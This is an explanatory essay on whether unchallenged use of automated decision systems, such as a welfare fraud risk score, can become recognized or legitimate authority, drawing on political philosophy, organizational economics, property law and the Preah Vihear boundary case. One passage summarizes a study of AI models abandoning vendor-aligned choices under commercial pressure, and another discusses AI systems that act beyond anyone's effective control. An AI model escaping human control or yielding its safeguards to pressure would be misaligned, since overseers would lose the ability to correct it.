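# How Unchallenged Control by Automated Systems Becomes Recognized Authority

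## Control, authority and recognition

Public agencies and companies use automated systems (software that produces scores, recommendations or decisions) in many matters that the law assigns to people. The software ranges from fixed rules to modern AI agents, and a person usually has the final say, at least formally. But when someone exercises a power for years and nobody objects, courts or officials can come to treat that power as rightful. Whether an automated system could gain lasting authority this way depends first on what "authority" means, since the word covers several things that often, but not always, occur together.

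Imagine a benefits officer in a city welfare department. A statute lets her suspend a payment when she suspects fraud. Each morning a program sends her forty claims with a risk score on each, and recommends suspension for every claim that scores above 80. In her first month she opened every file, but she rarely disagreed with the program, so now she signs whatever it recommends. Her manager knows this and has no complaint, and the claimants get a letter with her name at the bottom.

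De facto control is the power to settle outcomes in practice, whatever the formal rules say, and the officer in this office no longer has it. Recognized authority is control that people, officials or the law treat as entitled to obedience. Her signature alone does not show that anyone recognizes the score in this sense, because she may sign out of fatigue. Recognition would be present if she thought she ought to follow the score, or if her manager reprimanded her for departing from it. Legitimate authority is authority with a moral justification, whether or not anyone recognizes it. A score that everyone in the building respects could still lack legitimacy, for instance if it marked people down for moving house often. Some philosophers base the justification on consent and others on public benefit. There are also more demanding accounts of what authority claims, such as Joseph Raz's view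 that its directives replace a person's own reasons for acting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) applies the term "de facto authority" to a state whose rules people generally obey because many of them, or at least its officials, believe it has a right to rule. That belief makes it a case of recognized authority, which is more than de facto control. An earlier version of the entry notes that Thomas Hobbes and John Austin left the belief out and counted any power that secured order and obedience as de facto authority. Sociologists often write "legitimate" where philosophers would write "de facto", so Max Weber is not defending a regime when he calls it legitimate.

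### Weber on why people obey

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his will despite resistance. *Herrschaft*, translated as "imperative control", is the narrower probability that a given group will obey a command with a given content. He defined "discipline" as the probability that a group will obey promptly and automatically out of habit. The officer's mornings closely fit this definition of discipline.

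Weber did not think habit could hold a system of rule together for long. Nor could material advantage, personal loyalty or ideals, even in combination with habit. Rulers also need their subordinates to believe in their legitimacy, and he sorted that belief by its grounds:

- Legal authority rests on a belief in the legality of rules, and in the right of those who hold office under them to give commands. People owe obedience to the impersonal order, and to an official only within the scope of the office.
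- Traditional authority rests on a belief in the sanctity of old traditions and in the status of the person who rules under them.
- Charismatic authority rests on devotion to an exceptional individual, and it tends to fade if the leader keeps failing.

Risk scores fit poorly with Weber's traditional and charismatic grounds for authority. Staff might say that the department has always followed the score, or credit the program with superhuman accuracy, but Weber meant loyalty to a chief and trust in a prophet. The score's authority is more likely to be legal. The claimant obeys the letter because it comes from an office with the power to send it, and the score takes effect through that office.

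Weber also warned against inferring belief from obedience. People submit out of opportunism, or because they are helpless and have no acceptable alternative. A claimant who does not appeal may still think the procedure is a disgrace.

### Hart on what officials accept

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart focused on officials rather than the population. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that every developed legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", a shared standard by which officials identify what counts as law. In Britain, the standard is that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. This rule exists because courts and officials use it, and no higher rule makes it valid.

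Hart gave two conditions for a legal system to exist. Citizens must generally obey its valid rules, from any motive, and officials must accept its basic rules as common public standards. Officials who accept a rule treat departures from it, including their own, as lapses, whereas a person who obeys from fear or inertia need not think the conduct right or criticize anyone who acts otherwise.

This gives a usable test for the welfare department. If the officers sign from inertia, the score controls outcomes but lacks recognition. If they rebuke a colleague for paying a claimant who scored 85, they hold a common standard. The comparison is limited because Hart was describing the foundations of whole legal systems, not one department's working habit. He also insisted that custom ranks below legislation and can lose its legal status by statute, so a legislature could end the department's practice.

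Two features of Hart's account matter for unchallenged control. First, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* (2001) explains that the rules at the base of a legal system are law because officials embrace them, whatever their moral merit. Second, Suber, in *Hart's Theory of Acceptance*, reads Hart as allowing later acceptance to validate acts that exceeded authority when they were performed. Ronald Dworkin objected that officials routinely disagree about the basic criteria of law, so they share less acceptance than Hart's account requires. Some of Hart's defenders answer that such disputes are rare. Dworkin's objection is stronger in a welfare office, where there is no common standard if half the staff treat the score as final and half treat it as a hint.

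### How control leaves the person with the right to decide

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) offer a mechanism, which Weber and Hart do not, for how the officer lost control of decisions that are still formally hers. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, and attribute the gap between the two to information.

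In their model a principal can always overrule an agent, who proposes projects. By spending effort, the principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*. The agent learns it with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favorite. An uninformed principal approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because choosing blind could turn out worse. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. The principal's expected payoff is

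*u* = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is her profit from her preferred project, *α* is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the agent's preferred project, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort. She keeps investigating until the next unit of effort costs as much as it gains her, which happens when *g*′(*E*) = (1 − *eα*)*B*.

The right-hand side shrinks as the agent becomes better informed or its aims come closer to the principal's. If *e* and *α* are both 0.5, the marginal gain from checking is 0.75*B*. If both are 0.9, it is 0.19*B*. So a principal who stops checking a good agent is behaving sensibly, but she still loses real authority. Heavy workloads and urgent deadlines also discourage checking. The officer has forty claims to clear each morning.

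Aghion and Tirole separate this rubber-stamping from forbearance. A superior who knows what her subordinates are doing may let small matters pass to encourage initiative, but step in on large ones. Unlike a superior who never looked, she keeps control. The two can look identical from outside, which is one reason a low override rate (the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject) is hard to interpret.

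In Aghion and Tirole's model, the human agent works harder when he expects to get his way. This part does not transfer to software, because a scoring program has no such incentive, though the company that sells it may. The argument about checking still applies if checking takes time or money and the recommendations are usually good.

### Three degrees of recognition

Together these accounts suggest three things to look for in any claim that an automated system has gained authority.

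| Degree | What it means | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Deference in practice | People usually follow the output | Decisions track the output even where the file points the other way |
| Official acceptance | Officials treat the output as settling the matter | They cite it as sufficient reason and criticize colleagues who depart from it |
| Formal standing | A rule or statute gives the output a role | The text tells officials to consult the output, presume it correct or follow it |

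The forms of recognition in the table need not develop in order from habit to doctrine to law. In Kentucky, a risk assessment tool gained formal standing without judges routinely following it. A 2011 law required judges to consult the tool before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial. *Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025), a Leiden dissertation on the authority of digital technology, describes the legal scholar Megan Stevenson's findings. If the judges had followed the tool, 90% of defendants would have gone home without posting money. Fewer than a third did, and after a couple of years the release rate was lower than before the law. One likely reason is that many judges trusted their own judgment more.

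Long before software existed, people deferred to institutions that had no formal power over them. Weggemans notes that the Roman Senate had no legal right to command, yet the popular assembly usually did what it urged. The historian Theodor Mommsen called the Senate's influence "more than advice and less than command".

Even the claim that people defer to a system in practice needs evidence, since people who see a score do not always follow it. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in child protection in which some workers declined to open investigations into children with high risk scores. It reports that harm among those children was comparable to the average in the control group. The workers' decisions were therefore not obvious mistakes.

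### Who holds the authority

If the welfare department comes to treat the score as final, the authority might belong to the system itself, the department that operates it, or the company that supplies it.

The argument that the system itself has authority rests on how people experience it. Weggemans defines digital authority as the capacity of a technology to produce output that people accept, or act as if they accept, out of trust or respect. Users in this relationship feel that the machine has a right to be listened to, which makes it "an authority" in the way a medical specialist is. Being "in authority" means holding a position that entitles someone to decide. Digital systems generally hold no such position and depend on rules and human superiors for enforcement. Philosophers similarly distinguish theoretical authorities, whose judgments give people reasons to believe something, from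 practical authorities, whose directives give them reasons to act. A fraud score is a prediction, so at most it gives a reason to believe something. It becomes a reason to stop someone's rent money only because a department has decided to act on it.

Replacing the software would help to show whether authority lies with the software or with the department using it. If claimants and staff complied with a different program just as before, they would have been deferring to the department all along. In that case, recognizing the output as authoritative strengthens the department by giving it a way of deciding that looks neutral and is hard to argue with, without changing its legal powers.

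The vendor's position is less visible. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to commercial AI models and describes "stacked delegation," in which an organization delegates judgment to a system whose limits a vendor has already fixed. Park gave models 20 business dilemmas. Each offered a choice between a more commercial option and one in line with the vendor's training goals, such as halting production over a safety worry. He then added pressure from shareholders, a crisis or competitors, and counted how often models that had favored the vendor-aligned option switched to the commercial one. An open-weight Llama model switched in 67% of cases before its developer's alignment training and in 8.8% after it. A small GPT model switched in 25% and a small Claude model in 1.7%.

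Park deliberately kept the prompts short, so detailed instructions from a customer might move the models further, and business dilemmas differ from benefit claims. Some of the rigidity is also meant to prevent harm. Still, the Llama comparison isolates the effect of the developer's training, which a customer using a hosted model cannot undo. If officials treat such a model's output as settling the matter, the vendor shapes their decisions even though no one has recognized it as an authority. Weber would not have called this authority. He held that a bank able to dictate terms to its rivals through its market position has power over them, but has authority only if it can give them orders and expect them to obey because they are orders. On that view, a dominant supplier has de facto control, which works because people recognize the agency's authority.

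The difference between control and authority matters when things go wrong. Disputes over MiDAS, an automated system in Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, led to one suit against the agency and another against the vendors, neither of which names the software as a defendant. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which tabulates such litigation, records a $20 million outcome in the first suit and lists the second as ongoing.

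### Acquiescence and the four routes

A person acquiesces in a practice when they know of it and could object but do not. The officer's manager acquiesces in her signing, but claimants who have never heard of the score do not acquiesce in its use, however long they stay silent. Tacit consent is stricter. Board members tacitly consent when a chairman asks for objections and hears none, but the philosopher A. John Simmons holds that silence counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way, the way to object is clear and easy, and the consequences of dissent are not too harsh.

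Unchallenged use can become recognized or entrenched in four ways. Prescription gives someone a legal right after long, open and uncontested use, as when a villager who has crossed a neighbor's field for decades acquires a right of way. Custom is a general practice that those who follow it accept as binding. Regulatory forbearance is a regulator's choice not to use a power it has or may have, which lets a practice develop. Path dependence means that early steps make later reversal increasingly difficult.

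Unlike the other three, path dependence doesn't require anyone to accept or tolerate anything. Aghion and Tirole describe a principal who delegates a decision but can take it back at a cost, so she overrules the agent only when she stands to gain more than that cost. If the welfare department lets its trained investigators go and rebuilds its records around the score, the cost rises, and the officer still has the statutory power to say no but has reason to use it in fewer and fewer cases.

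## Can long acceptance turn power into a right?

Political philosophers have argued for more than three centuries about whether time can give a ruler a right to rule. They mostly had kings and parliaments in mind, but the same question arises in the welfare department, of whether people ought to go along with something because they have done so for years.

### Hume on how usurpers become lawful

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked the theory that rulers owe their authority to the people's consent. He wrote that almost all known governments started in conquest or usurpation, and that their subjects first obeyed out of fear. Over time the subjects grew used to the ruling family and came to regard it as lawful.

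In Hume's account, subjects consent to a prince's rule because they already believe that long possession has given him a title to rule. Their consent therefore results from recognized authority and cannot also be its source. Hume imagined a usurper who holds a country for a dozen years with troops so disciplined that nobody murmurs. He thought it absurd to infer from this silence that people who hate the usurper have promised him allegiance.

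Hume based the duty to obey on the needs of society instead. His argument, which he set out more fully in *Of the objects of allegiance*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), runs roughly as follows:

1. Large societies cannot survive without government, and government is useless unless people obey it.
2. This gives everyone a reason to obey some government, but it does not tell them which one.
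3. If everyone backed whichever ruler they thought best for the public, they would disagree, and the disorder would return.
4. People therefore need a way to identify their ruler without judging merit, and long possession provides one.

Hume also argued that people quickly come to feel they own a horse or a suit of clothes, whereas a century is barely enough to establish a new government. But an established ruler gains a title to an additional power much sooner. French kings had held absolute power for only about two reigns when Frenchmen already found talk of their liberties extravagant. A risk score in a welfare department resembles such an additional power, since claimants already accept that the department can suspend payments. If Hume was right, they could come to accept the score's authority within years. His evidence was only a handful of historical examples, though, and modern experiments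 on longevity test more directly whether people accept things because they have lasted.

Hume thought that later recognition could even legitimize an earlier claim to power. William of Orange's accession to the English throne was disputed, but Hume considered it beyond doubt once three successors had ruled on the same title.

Still, Hume did not think long rule was enough to create a right. The house of Lancaster ruled England for about sixty years, yet its rivals' supporters multiplied. In *Of the measures of allegiance*, also part of the *Treatise*, he argued that the duty to obey ends when government largely stops serving the public interest. Custom could not be the whole foundation of that duty, because something else must have first led people to obey.

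Hume's argument from long possession is weaker for software than for kings. He gave possession extra weight in politics because changing a government usually meant bloodshed. Retiring a risk score may be expensive, but it doesn't cause bloodshed. Hume also held that general opinion is the only standard for settling moral questions. If so, a settled belief that a ruler has a right to rule comes close to proving it, and recognized authority is nearly the same as legitimate authority. Anyone who thinks a whole society can be wrong about its rulers will reject that standard.

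### Burke on prescription

The politician Edmund Burke made a stronger claim for the authority of age. In 1782 William Pitt the Younger asked the House of Commons to examine how it represented the country. Nearly empty boroughs elected two members each, while some populous new towns elected none. Burke drafted a reply, the *Speech on the Reform of the Representation of the Commons in Parliament*, but never delivered it. He agreed that nobody had designed the constitution from a theory, but argued that its sole authority was that it had existed "time out of mind". He called prescription, the legal principle that long possession creates a right, "the most solid of all titles", to government as well as to property.

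Burke also argued that a nation's long success under an arrangement is a reason to presume that arrangement better than any untried project. He saw an old constitution as the choice of many generations, and so a better guide than a single election. He thought that individuals and crowds act foolishly in haste, but that humanity as a whole usually acts rightly when it has time.

Burke told critics who called the constitution simply bad to look at its effects. He asked whether Cornwall, which had many seats in Parliament, had better roads and prisons than Yorkshire, and whether Warwick, which had members, was richer or freer than Birmingham. Loughlin (2015) accordingly reads Burke as holding that a government's authority comes from the ends it achieves, not from how it was set up. On this reading, age is good evidence of merit but no substitute for it. A glossary to Burke's *Reflections on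 the Revolution in France* by Early Modern Texts, a publisher of modernized classics, attributes a stronger claim to him: long usage can gradually make a government lawful even if it began in violence. The two readings can disagree about whether an old institution keeps its authority once it starts to work badly. Parliament redistributed the seats in 1832, and the anarchy that Burke expected from the reformers' principles did not follow.

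Burke's presumption, which some judges have since applied to government powers, depends on people having felt the results of an arrangement and adjusted it. A fraud score used for ten years lacks that history if nobody traced what happened to the people it wrongly flagged. The vendor may also have replaced the model several times, so the ten years of experience would be spread across several programs. But a system that handles thousands of cases a month, with someone checking the outcomes, could justify a presumption much faster than a parliament could.

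Prescription can also work against those in power. In *Acquisitive prescription and fundamental rights*, Duxbury (2016) describes how seventeenth-century parliamentarians invoked it against the Crown's misuse of its prerogative. By the same reasoning, claimants who have always been able to put their case to a person could argue that long use protects their right to do so.

### Tacit consent and the sleeping passenger

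The consent theory that Hume attacked is best known from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke argued that because people are naturally free, only their own consent can place them under political power. He wrote that an argument from what has been to what ought to be "has no great force". He also held that a father cannot give away his son's freedom, so each person has to consent on coming of age.

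Most people never say that they consent, so Locke relied on tacit consent. He argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its highways agrees to obey its laws in the meantime. This obligation is limited. A landowner who has consented only tacitly is free to leave once he gives up the land, and a foreigner does not become a member of a society even by living quietly under its laws all his life. By the same reasoning, years of compliance might oblige a claimant to follow the department's rules while she receives benefits, without giving the department a permanent right to decide by score.

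Hume replied that people consent tacitly only when they think they have a choice. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on daily wages cannot simply leave his country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. Staying aboard hardly shows that the man freely accepts the captain's rule, since he could leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. Hume thought the best example of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws.

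The welfare claimant is much more like the passenger, because she cannot take her claim to a rival department and may not know that the score exists. The officer is closer to the foreigner if she took the job knowing how the office worked.

Unlike Hume's passenger, who knows that he is at sea, some people may not notice that they lack a real choice. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that an AI system can offer many options without obvious force, yet frame them so that one path seems to be the person's own. If the person then follows a recommendation or fails to appeal, it looks to others like a choice. Ji focuses mainly on decisions that shape a life, such as choosing a career, and relies on illustrative cases, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

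### Paine and Waldron on time and past wrongs

Thomas Paine, the radical pamphleteer, denied that time could create a right. He wrote *The Rights of Man* (1791) in answer to Burke's attack on the French Revolution. Burke had cited the English Parliament of 1688, which submitted itself and its descendants to William and Mary for ever. Paine replied that no generation owns the next, so no parliament can bind its descendants. He added that even parents had no legal control over their children past the age of twenty-one.

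In his *Dissertation on the First Principles of Government* (1795), Paine argued that a power that had no right to begin has no right to continue, and that a wrong that began a thousand years ago is as much a wrong as one that began today. He also estimated that within about twenty-one years, people who were too young to have a say when a law passed become the majority of adults.

Hume had already answered this kind of argument. Human generations overlap, unlike those of silkworms or butterflies, so newcomers mostly have to fit in with existing institutions. He also pointed out that every title to land or houses must rest on fraud or injustice somewhere in its past. If Paine's rule applied to property too, hardly anyone would have a valid title to their home.

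Paine himself had to explain why old laws still bind people. He answered that they draw their force from the living, who could repeal them but have not, and "the non-repealing passes for consent". By this reasoning, acquiescence can give a law authority, but only where people could realistically repeal it. The welfare officers drifted into signing, so there is no decision to repeal, and the lack of a repeal is little evidence of consent.

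The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron took a position between Hume's and Paine's. His article *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) concerns land that colonists took from indigenous peoples. He imagined several groups on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole. One group starts using another's hole without permission, which is wrong. Then a drought dries up every hole except that one. Justice now requires the owners to share, so the intruders may keep drinking there. The drought, rather than the passage of time, changes what people owe.

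Waldron thought that a claim to recover something can weaken as people build their lives around other things. But some things, such as a burial ground, may keep their importance, and he did not claim that changed circumstances had cancelled every historic injustice.

Suppose the officers improperly hand over their decisions to a program, and then a recession triples the number of claims. If they can no longer pay people on time without the program, it may be right to keep using it for now. But that would not mean the handover was right or that the arrangement should outlast the recession. The officers did not cause the recession, just as nobody in Waldron's example caused the drought. A department has a weaker case if it says it cannot manage without the software after dismissing its investigators.

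### Could a reliable system meet Raz's condition?

Joseph Raz's account of legitimate authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), gives history a much smaller role. On his view, an authority is normally legitimate over someone if that person would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. The directives should reflect those reasons. Once the authority issues them, they replace the person's own weighing of the reasons rather than adding one more consideration. Raz later added that getting the right answer must be more important than deciding for oneself, a condition that choosing whom to marry would presumably fail.

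A reliable score seems to do well here. Suppose the officer gets 85 of 100 cases right by herself, but would get 92 right by always following the score. If she overrides it in ten cases where she feels strongly, and it was right in six of them, she loses six correct decisions, gains four, and ends with 90. This is why Raz thought directives should replace a person's own weighing. Someone who reconsiders every case can lose the benefit of having an authority.

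But the score has to be reliable about the facts that bear on the officer's decision. It may predict which claims investigators will label as fraud, while her reasons depend on who actually committed fraud and what a suspension would do to them. Raz also held that authority varies with the person and the subject. For example, an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. Likewise, if the officer knows that the program makes errors on the files of people just out of hospital, she should use her own judgment in those cases, even if the program is accurate on average. Some of her reasons may also be unrelated to accuracy. If the law entitles a claimant to have an official consider the case, the officer cannot meet that duty by following the score.

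For Raz, a long history matters mainly as evidence of performance. Ten years of checked outcomes would support deferring to the score, but a lack of complaints over the same period would be little evidence by itself.

Raz also thought that every authority, even an illegitimate one, claims a right to rule, and that its directives must express someone's view of what people ought to do. A score claims no such right, so Raz's account also places the authority with the department, however accurate the program is. A chatbot can produce the sentence "you must comply", but that doesn't amount to claiming a right to rule, since a printed sign can carry the same sentence. This objection would weaken if AI agents came to hold and defend views about what people should do. Officials might still recognize a score as an authority, though it could not be a legitimate one in Raz's sense.

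### Who exercises the power, and how

Using a score could help the officer decide well and still wrong the claimant. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, applies the title term to computational systems that people use to exercise power over others by shaping what they can know, what they can have and what options are open to them. He argues that good results cannot fully justify such power. Even when someone uses it well, it can limit the freedom of those subject to it, place them in an unequal relationship and take shared decisions away from the public.

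Lazar therefore asks what the power is for, how it is used and who uses it. The ends must be justified. The procedure should treat like cases alike, give people reasons they can understand, let them contest decisions and provide for removing officials who persistently misuse their power. The people in charge must also have the authority to decide within their institution. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) illustrates this last requirement with a bail hearing, where Magistrate Smith is entitled to set the conditions and Joe is not, even if Joe might choose better ones.

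Lazar's example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when contact-tracing apps needed a Bluetooth protocol from Google and Apple to work properly. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but he objects that public health authorities in democracies should have made the choice. Consulting the people affected would not have been enough if the companies still had the final say.

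He also considers systems that count as exercising power themselves because they can substantially affect people, could act otherwise and are not under anyone's effective control. He thinks it extremely unlikely that such a system could be a justified authority, even if developers aligned it with human values, because a society that hands its government over to the system no longer governs itself. Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) raises the prior question of on what basis AI labs consider themselves democratically authorized to build such powerful systems at all.

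Part of this case depends on current models being hard to understand and predict, so better tools could weaken it. The objection about self-government would remain, though its reach is debatable. A legislature that adopts a score openly, gives claimants a hearing and can repeal the law has arguably governed itself. The welfare department did none of this. Lazar writes that people have "automatically accepted" the power of such systems, and by his standards such acceptance does not authorize anyone.

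### What argument can settle

*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) calls the shift toward governance by automated authorities both inevitable and potentially desirable. Philosophical argument can help assess whether the shift is desirable by showing whether, and on what conditions, an automated system would deserve recognition, but it cannot show whether people will recognize it. Hume's account of how subjects come to accept a usurper could be accurate even if Paine was right that the usurper never gains a right. Britain still has a hereditary monarch, though Paine thought it as certain as anything in Euclid that hereditary government has no right to exist. Officials might also ignore a system that met every philosopher's conditions, just as Kentucky's judges often departed from a tool they were legally required to consult.

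## Silence and long use in property and international law

Property law conflicts with Paine's view that no length of time can turn a wrong into a right. In most legal systems, someone who occupies another person's land for long enough, under certain conditions, becomes its owner. The usual reasons are practical. Witnesses die, documents get lost, and people build on land they believe is theirs. Most of the conditions that lawmakers and judges attach make sure that the owner had a fair chance to object.

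### How an occupier becomes an owner

Adverse possession is the rule in English and American law by which an occupier can defeat an owner's title. Suppose a farmer fences off a strip of his neighbor's field and grazes sheep on it. He must control the strip as an owner would, which usually means keeping everyone else out, and his possession must be:

- Open. The neighbor need not know about the sheep, but an attentive owner who visited the field would see them.
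- Continuous. Grazing every summer may be enough on land that is only good for summer grazing, but if the farmer abandons the strip for several years, the count starts again.
- Uncontested. The neighbor can stop the clock by suing for the land or retaking it.
- Long enough. The traditional period in England is twelve years, and American states have chosen periods from about five years to more than twenty.
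- Without permission. A tenant does not gain a house by living in it, however many years he pays rent.

Permission was central to the English case *J. A. Pye (Oxford) Ltd v Graham*. The Grahams, a farming family, grazed about 25 hectares of a developer's land under a written agreement. When the agreement expired, the developer refused to renew it, but the Grahams stayed. In 2002 the House of Lords ruled that the land had become theirs. Only the years after the developer stopped giving permission counted toward their claim.

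The Roman equivalent was *usucapio*, or "acquisition by use". The Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest code, required two years of possession for land and one year for most other things. Later jurists added stricter conditions. Nobody could acquire stolen goods this way, or land that someone had seized by force. The possessor also needed a recognized ground for possession, such as a purchase or a gift, and had to have received the thing in good faith. For example, if a man bought a borrowed ox from an heir who thought he had inherited it, the buyer owned the ox after a year, even if he learned the truth in the meantime. English law and most American states do not require good faith, so even a deliberate squatter can gain title.

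### Without force, secrecy or permission

The formula *nec vi, nec clam, nec precario* (without force, secrecy or permission) comes from a related part of Roman law. While the ownership of a piece of land was still undecided, a magistrate would protect its current possessor unless he had taken it from his opponent by force, in secret, or with permission that the opponent could withdraw at any time. These defects mattered only between the two parties, so a man who had seized a field from one neighbor could still get protection against another.

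English judges later applied the formula to rights over someone else's land, such as rights of way, which typically take twenty years to acquire. They read "force" to include breaking a lock or carrying on despite clear objections. In 1902, a court refused a London dock owner the right to keep iron rods under his neighbor's wharf. The rods had held up the side of his dock for more than twenty years, but hardly anything showed on the surface, so the court considered the use secret.

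Permission and acquiescence have opposite effects, though they are easy to confuse. A landowner who sees people crossing his field every day and does nothing acquiesces, which helps them gain a right of way. If he tells them they may cross until he changes his mind, they have permission and gain no such right. In a 1903 case, a man had paid fifteen shillings a year to take carts through an inn's yard, and the House of Lords treated the payment as a sign that he had permission. An owner can therefore protect his rights without turning anyone away by explicitly giving permission.

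### The temple and the map

States can also lose territory by staying silent. The best-known example concerns Preah Vihear, a ruined temple on a cliff in the Dangrek mountains, between Thailand (then Siam) and Cambodia (then part of French Indochina). A 1904 treaty between France and Siam placed the frontier along the watershed and left the exact line to a commission of French and Siamese officers. The commission traveled along the mountains in the winter of 1906–07, but stopped meeting without recording a decision about the stretch near the temple. Late in 1907, French officers finished a map of that stretch that put the temple in Cambodia.

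In *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear (Cambodia v. Thailand)* (1962), the International Court of Justice agreed with Thailand that the map was not binding when it appeared, because the commission had never approved it. The Court then examined how Siam had treated the map. In 1908 France delivered fifty sets of the maps, and Siam's interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French and asked for fifteen more for provincial governors. In 1930 he visited the temple, where a French official received him with the French flag flying, and Siam did not protest. A Thai survey in 1934–35 indicated that the map departed from the watershed, yet Thailand's survey department produced a map in 1937 that still showed the temple in Cambodia. In 1947 Thailand complained to a conciliation commission about several parts of the frontier, but not this one. It later stationed guards at the temple and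 did not answer French diplomatic notes. It first questioned the map in 1958, in talks with Cambodia.

The Court ruled for Cambodia by nine votes to three. It reasoned that the two governments were free to adopt the line themselves, whatever the commission had done. If Siam disagreed with the maps, it was expected to object within a reasonable time of receiving them. Because it didn't, the Court found that it "must be held to have acquiesced".

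Thailand also argued that it had accepted the map only because it believed the line was accurate. The Court answered that a party cannot rely on a mistake that it helped to cause, could have avoided, or had reason to suspect. Siam had asked French officers to draw the maps and had accepted them without investigating them itself. Siamese members of the commission had received copies, and anyone who looked could see that the line ran well north of the temple.

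The judges also held that, even if Siam's acceptance of the map in 1908 was in doubt, Thailand could no longer deny it. Thailand had enjoyed the benefits of the settlement for fifty years, including a stable frontier, while France and Cambodia had relied on its acceptance. The Court also thought that a frontier would never be stable if either side could reopen it whenever someone found an error, so it did not decide whether the map was wrong.

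Cambodia won because Siam had accepted a boundary line, not because Cambodia had occupied the temple for long enough, so this was not strictly a case of prescription. The Court acknowledged that France and Cambodia had performed very few acts of administration there.

### Why three judges disagreed

The Australian judge Percy Spender was sure the map was wrong. In *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Percy Spender*, Spender (1962) traced the error to a river, the O'Tasem, which runs south of a mountain near the temple but appeared north of it on the map. The French officers then drew the watershed correctly from incorrect contour lines, which moved the frontier up to two kilometers north. Neither side discovered the misplaced river until the case had begun.

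Spender argued that Siam could not have checked the line in 1908. The field notes were in France, and Siam lacked the equipment and training to survey the mountains itself. France knew of this dependence and welcomed it. In 1909 its minister in Bangkok described a plan to bring the Siamese "to appeal invariably for our help" with mapmaking. Spender thought that a state in this position was trusting an expert, and that its silence was little evidence that it agreed to be bound even if the expert was wrong.

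He also set out a strict test for preclusion, or estoppel, which prevents a state from contesting a point because of its past conduct. The state must have made a clear representation, and the other side must have been entitled to rely on it and have done so. That reliance must have harmed the other side or benefited the state that made the representation. Spender found that France had relied on its own surveyors, and he saw no evidence that it had relied on Siam's silence.

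The Chinese judge Wellington Koo doubted that Siam's officials had noticed the temple on the map. Koo (1962), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Wellington Koo*, calculated that the 500 meters between the line and the temple area was only 2.5 millimeters at the map's scale, and he found the temple's mark hard to make out among the contour lines. He also thought that Siam had good reason to keep quiet. Prince Damrong's daughter, who was with him in 1930, said it was generally known that a protest would give the French an excuse to seize more territory. The third dissenter, Moreno Quintana (1962), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana (translation)*, likewise held that the temple belonged to Thailand.

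The dissenters' case is strongest for 1908, when Siam had no independent means of checking the line, and weaker after the survey of 1934–35. Fear of France does not explain why Thailand stayed silent about the temple in 1947, when it was asking for whole provinces back. Koo replied that a small temple would have seemed out of place among such claims, but Thailand could easily have added a single sentence reserving its position.

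The ruling did not end the border dispute. According to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Strongly Protests Thai PM's Visit to Cambodian Territory in Preah Vihear* (2026), Cambodia objected in August 2026 when Thailand's prime minister visited an area that Cambodia says Thai forces are occupying illegally. Cambodia cited maps on the same scale from the old boundary commissions and insisted that no legal right can arise from an unlawful act. Such a protest may not move any troops, but it prevents anyone from later claiming that Cambodia agreed by staying silent.

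### When silence counts as acceptance

The judges in 1962 had no agreed test for what silence proves. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out a test for custom in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018). Under that test, a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as law if it was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

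The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* explain both conditions. A state is in a position to react if it knows about the practice, or if the practice is so public that others must assume it knows. It must also have had enough time and ability to act. Circumstances call for a reaction when, for instance, the practice harms the state's own interests or rights. Even then, its silence may have another explanation. Some time has to pass, but no fixed number of years is necessary. Habit alone is never enough. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, for example, but nobody thinks the law requires it.

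Some governments thought this still gave silence too much weight. In the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 21st meeting* (2018), Portugal's delegate warned that it might place an excessive burden on states without the means to react, and so increase inequality between rich and poor states. Czechia objected that different forms of inaction do not all mean the same thing. Earlier, in comments to the International Law Commission on a related provision, the United States, Israel, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Singapore had stressed that inaction should count as state practice only when it is deliberate. The United States wanted the commentary to add that nobody should presume inaction is deliberate.

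The requirement of ability partly answers Portugal. On Spender's account of the facts, Siam would not have met it in 1908. But a small foreign ministry may still be treated as knowing about practices that nobody there has had time to read about, because publicity can substitute for actual knowledge.

A state that objects to a new customary rule can be exempt from it even if every other state accepts it. To become a "persistent objector", the state must object while the rule is still forming, state its objection clearly, make it known to other states, and maintain it. It need not protest on every occasion, but it must repeat its objection whenever silence would suggest acceptance. The exemption applies only to the objector, although the rule may never form if enough states object.

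### Applying the conditions to an automated system

Software cannot hold rights, so any right that came from long use of the welfare department's risk score would belong to the department or the vendor.

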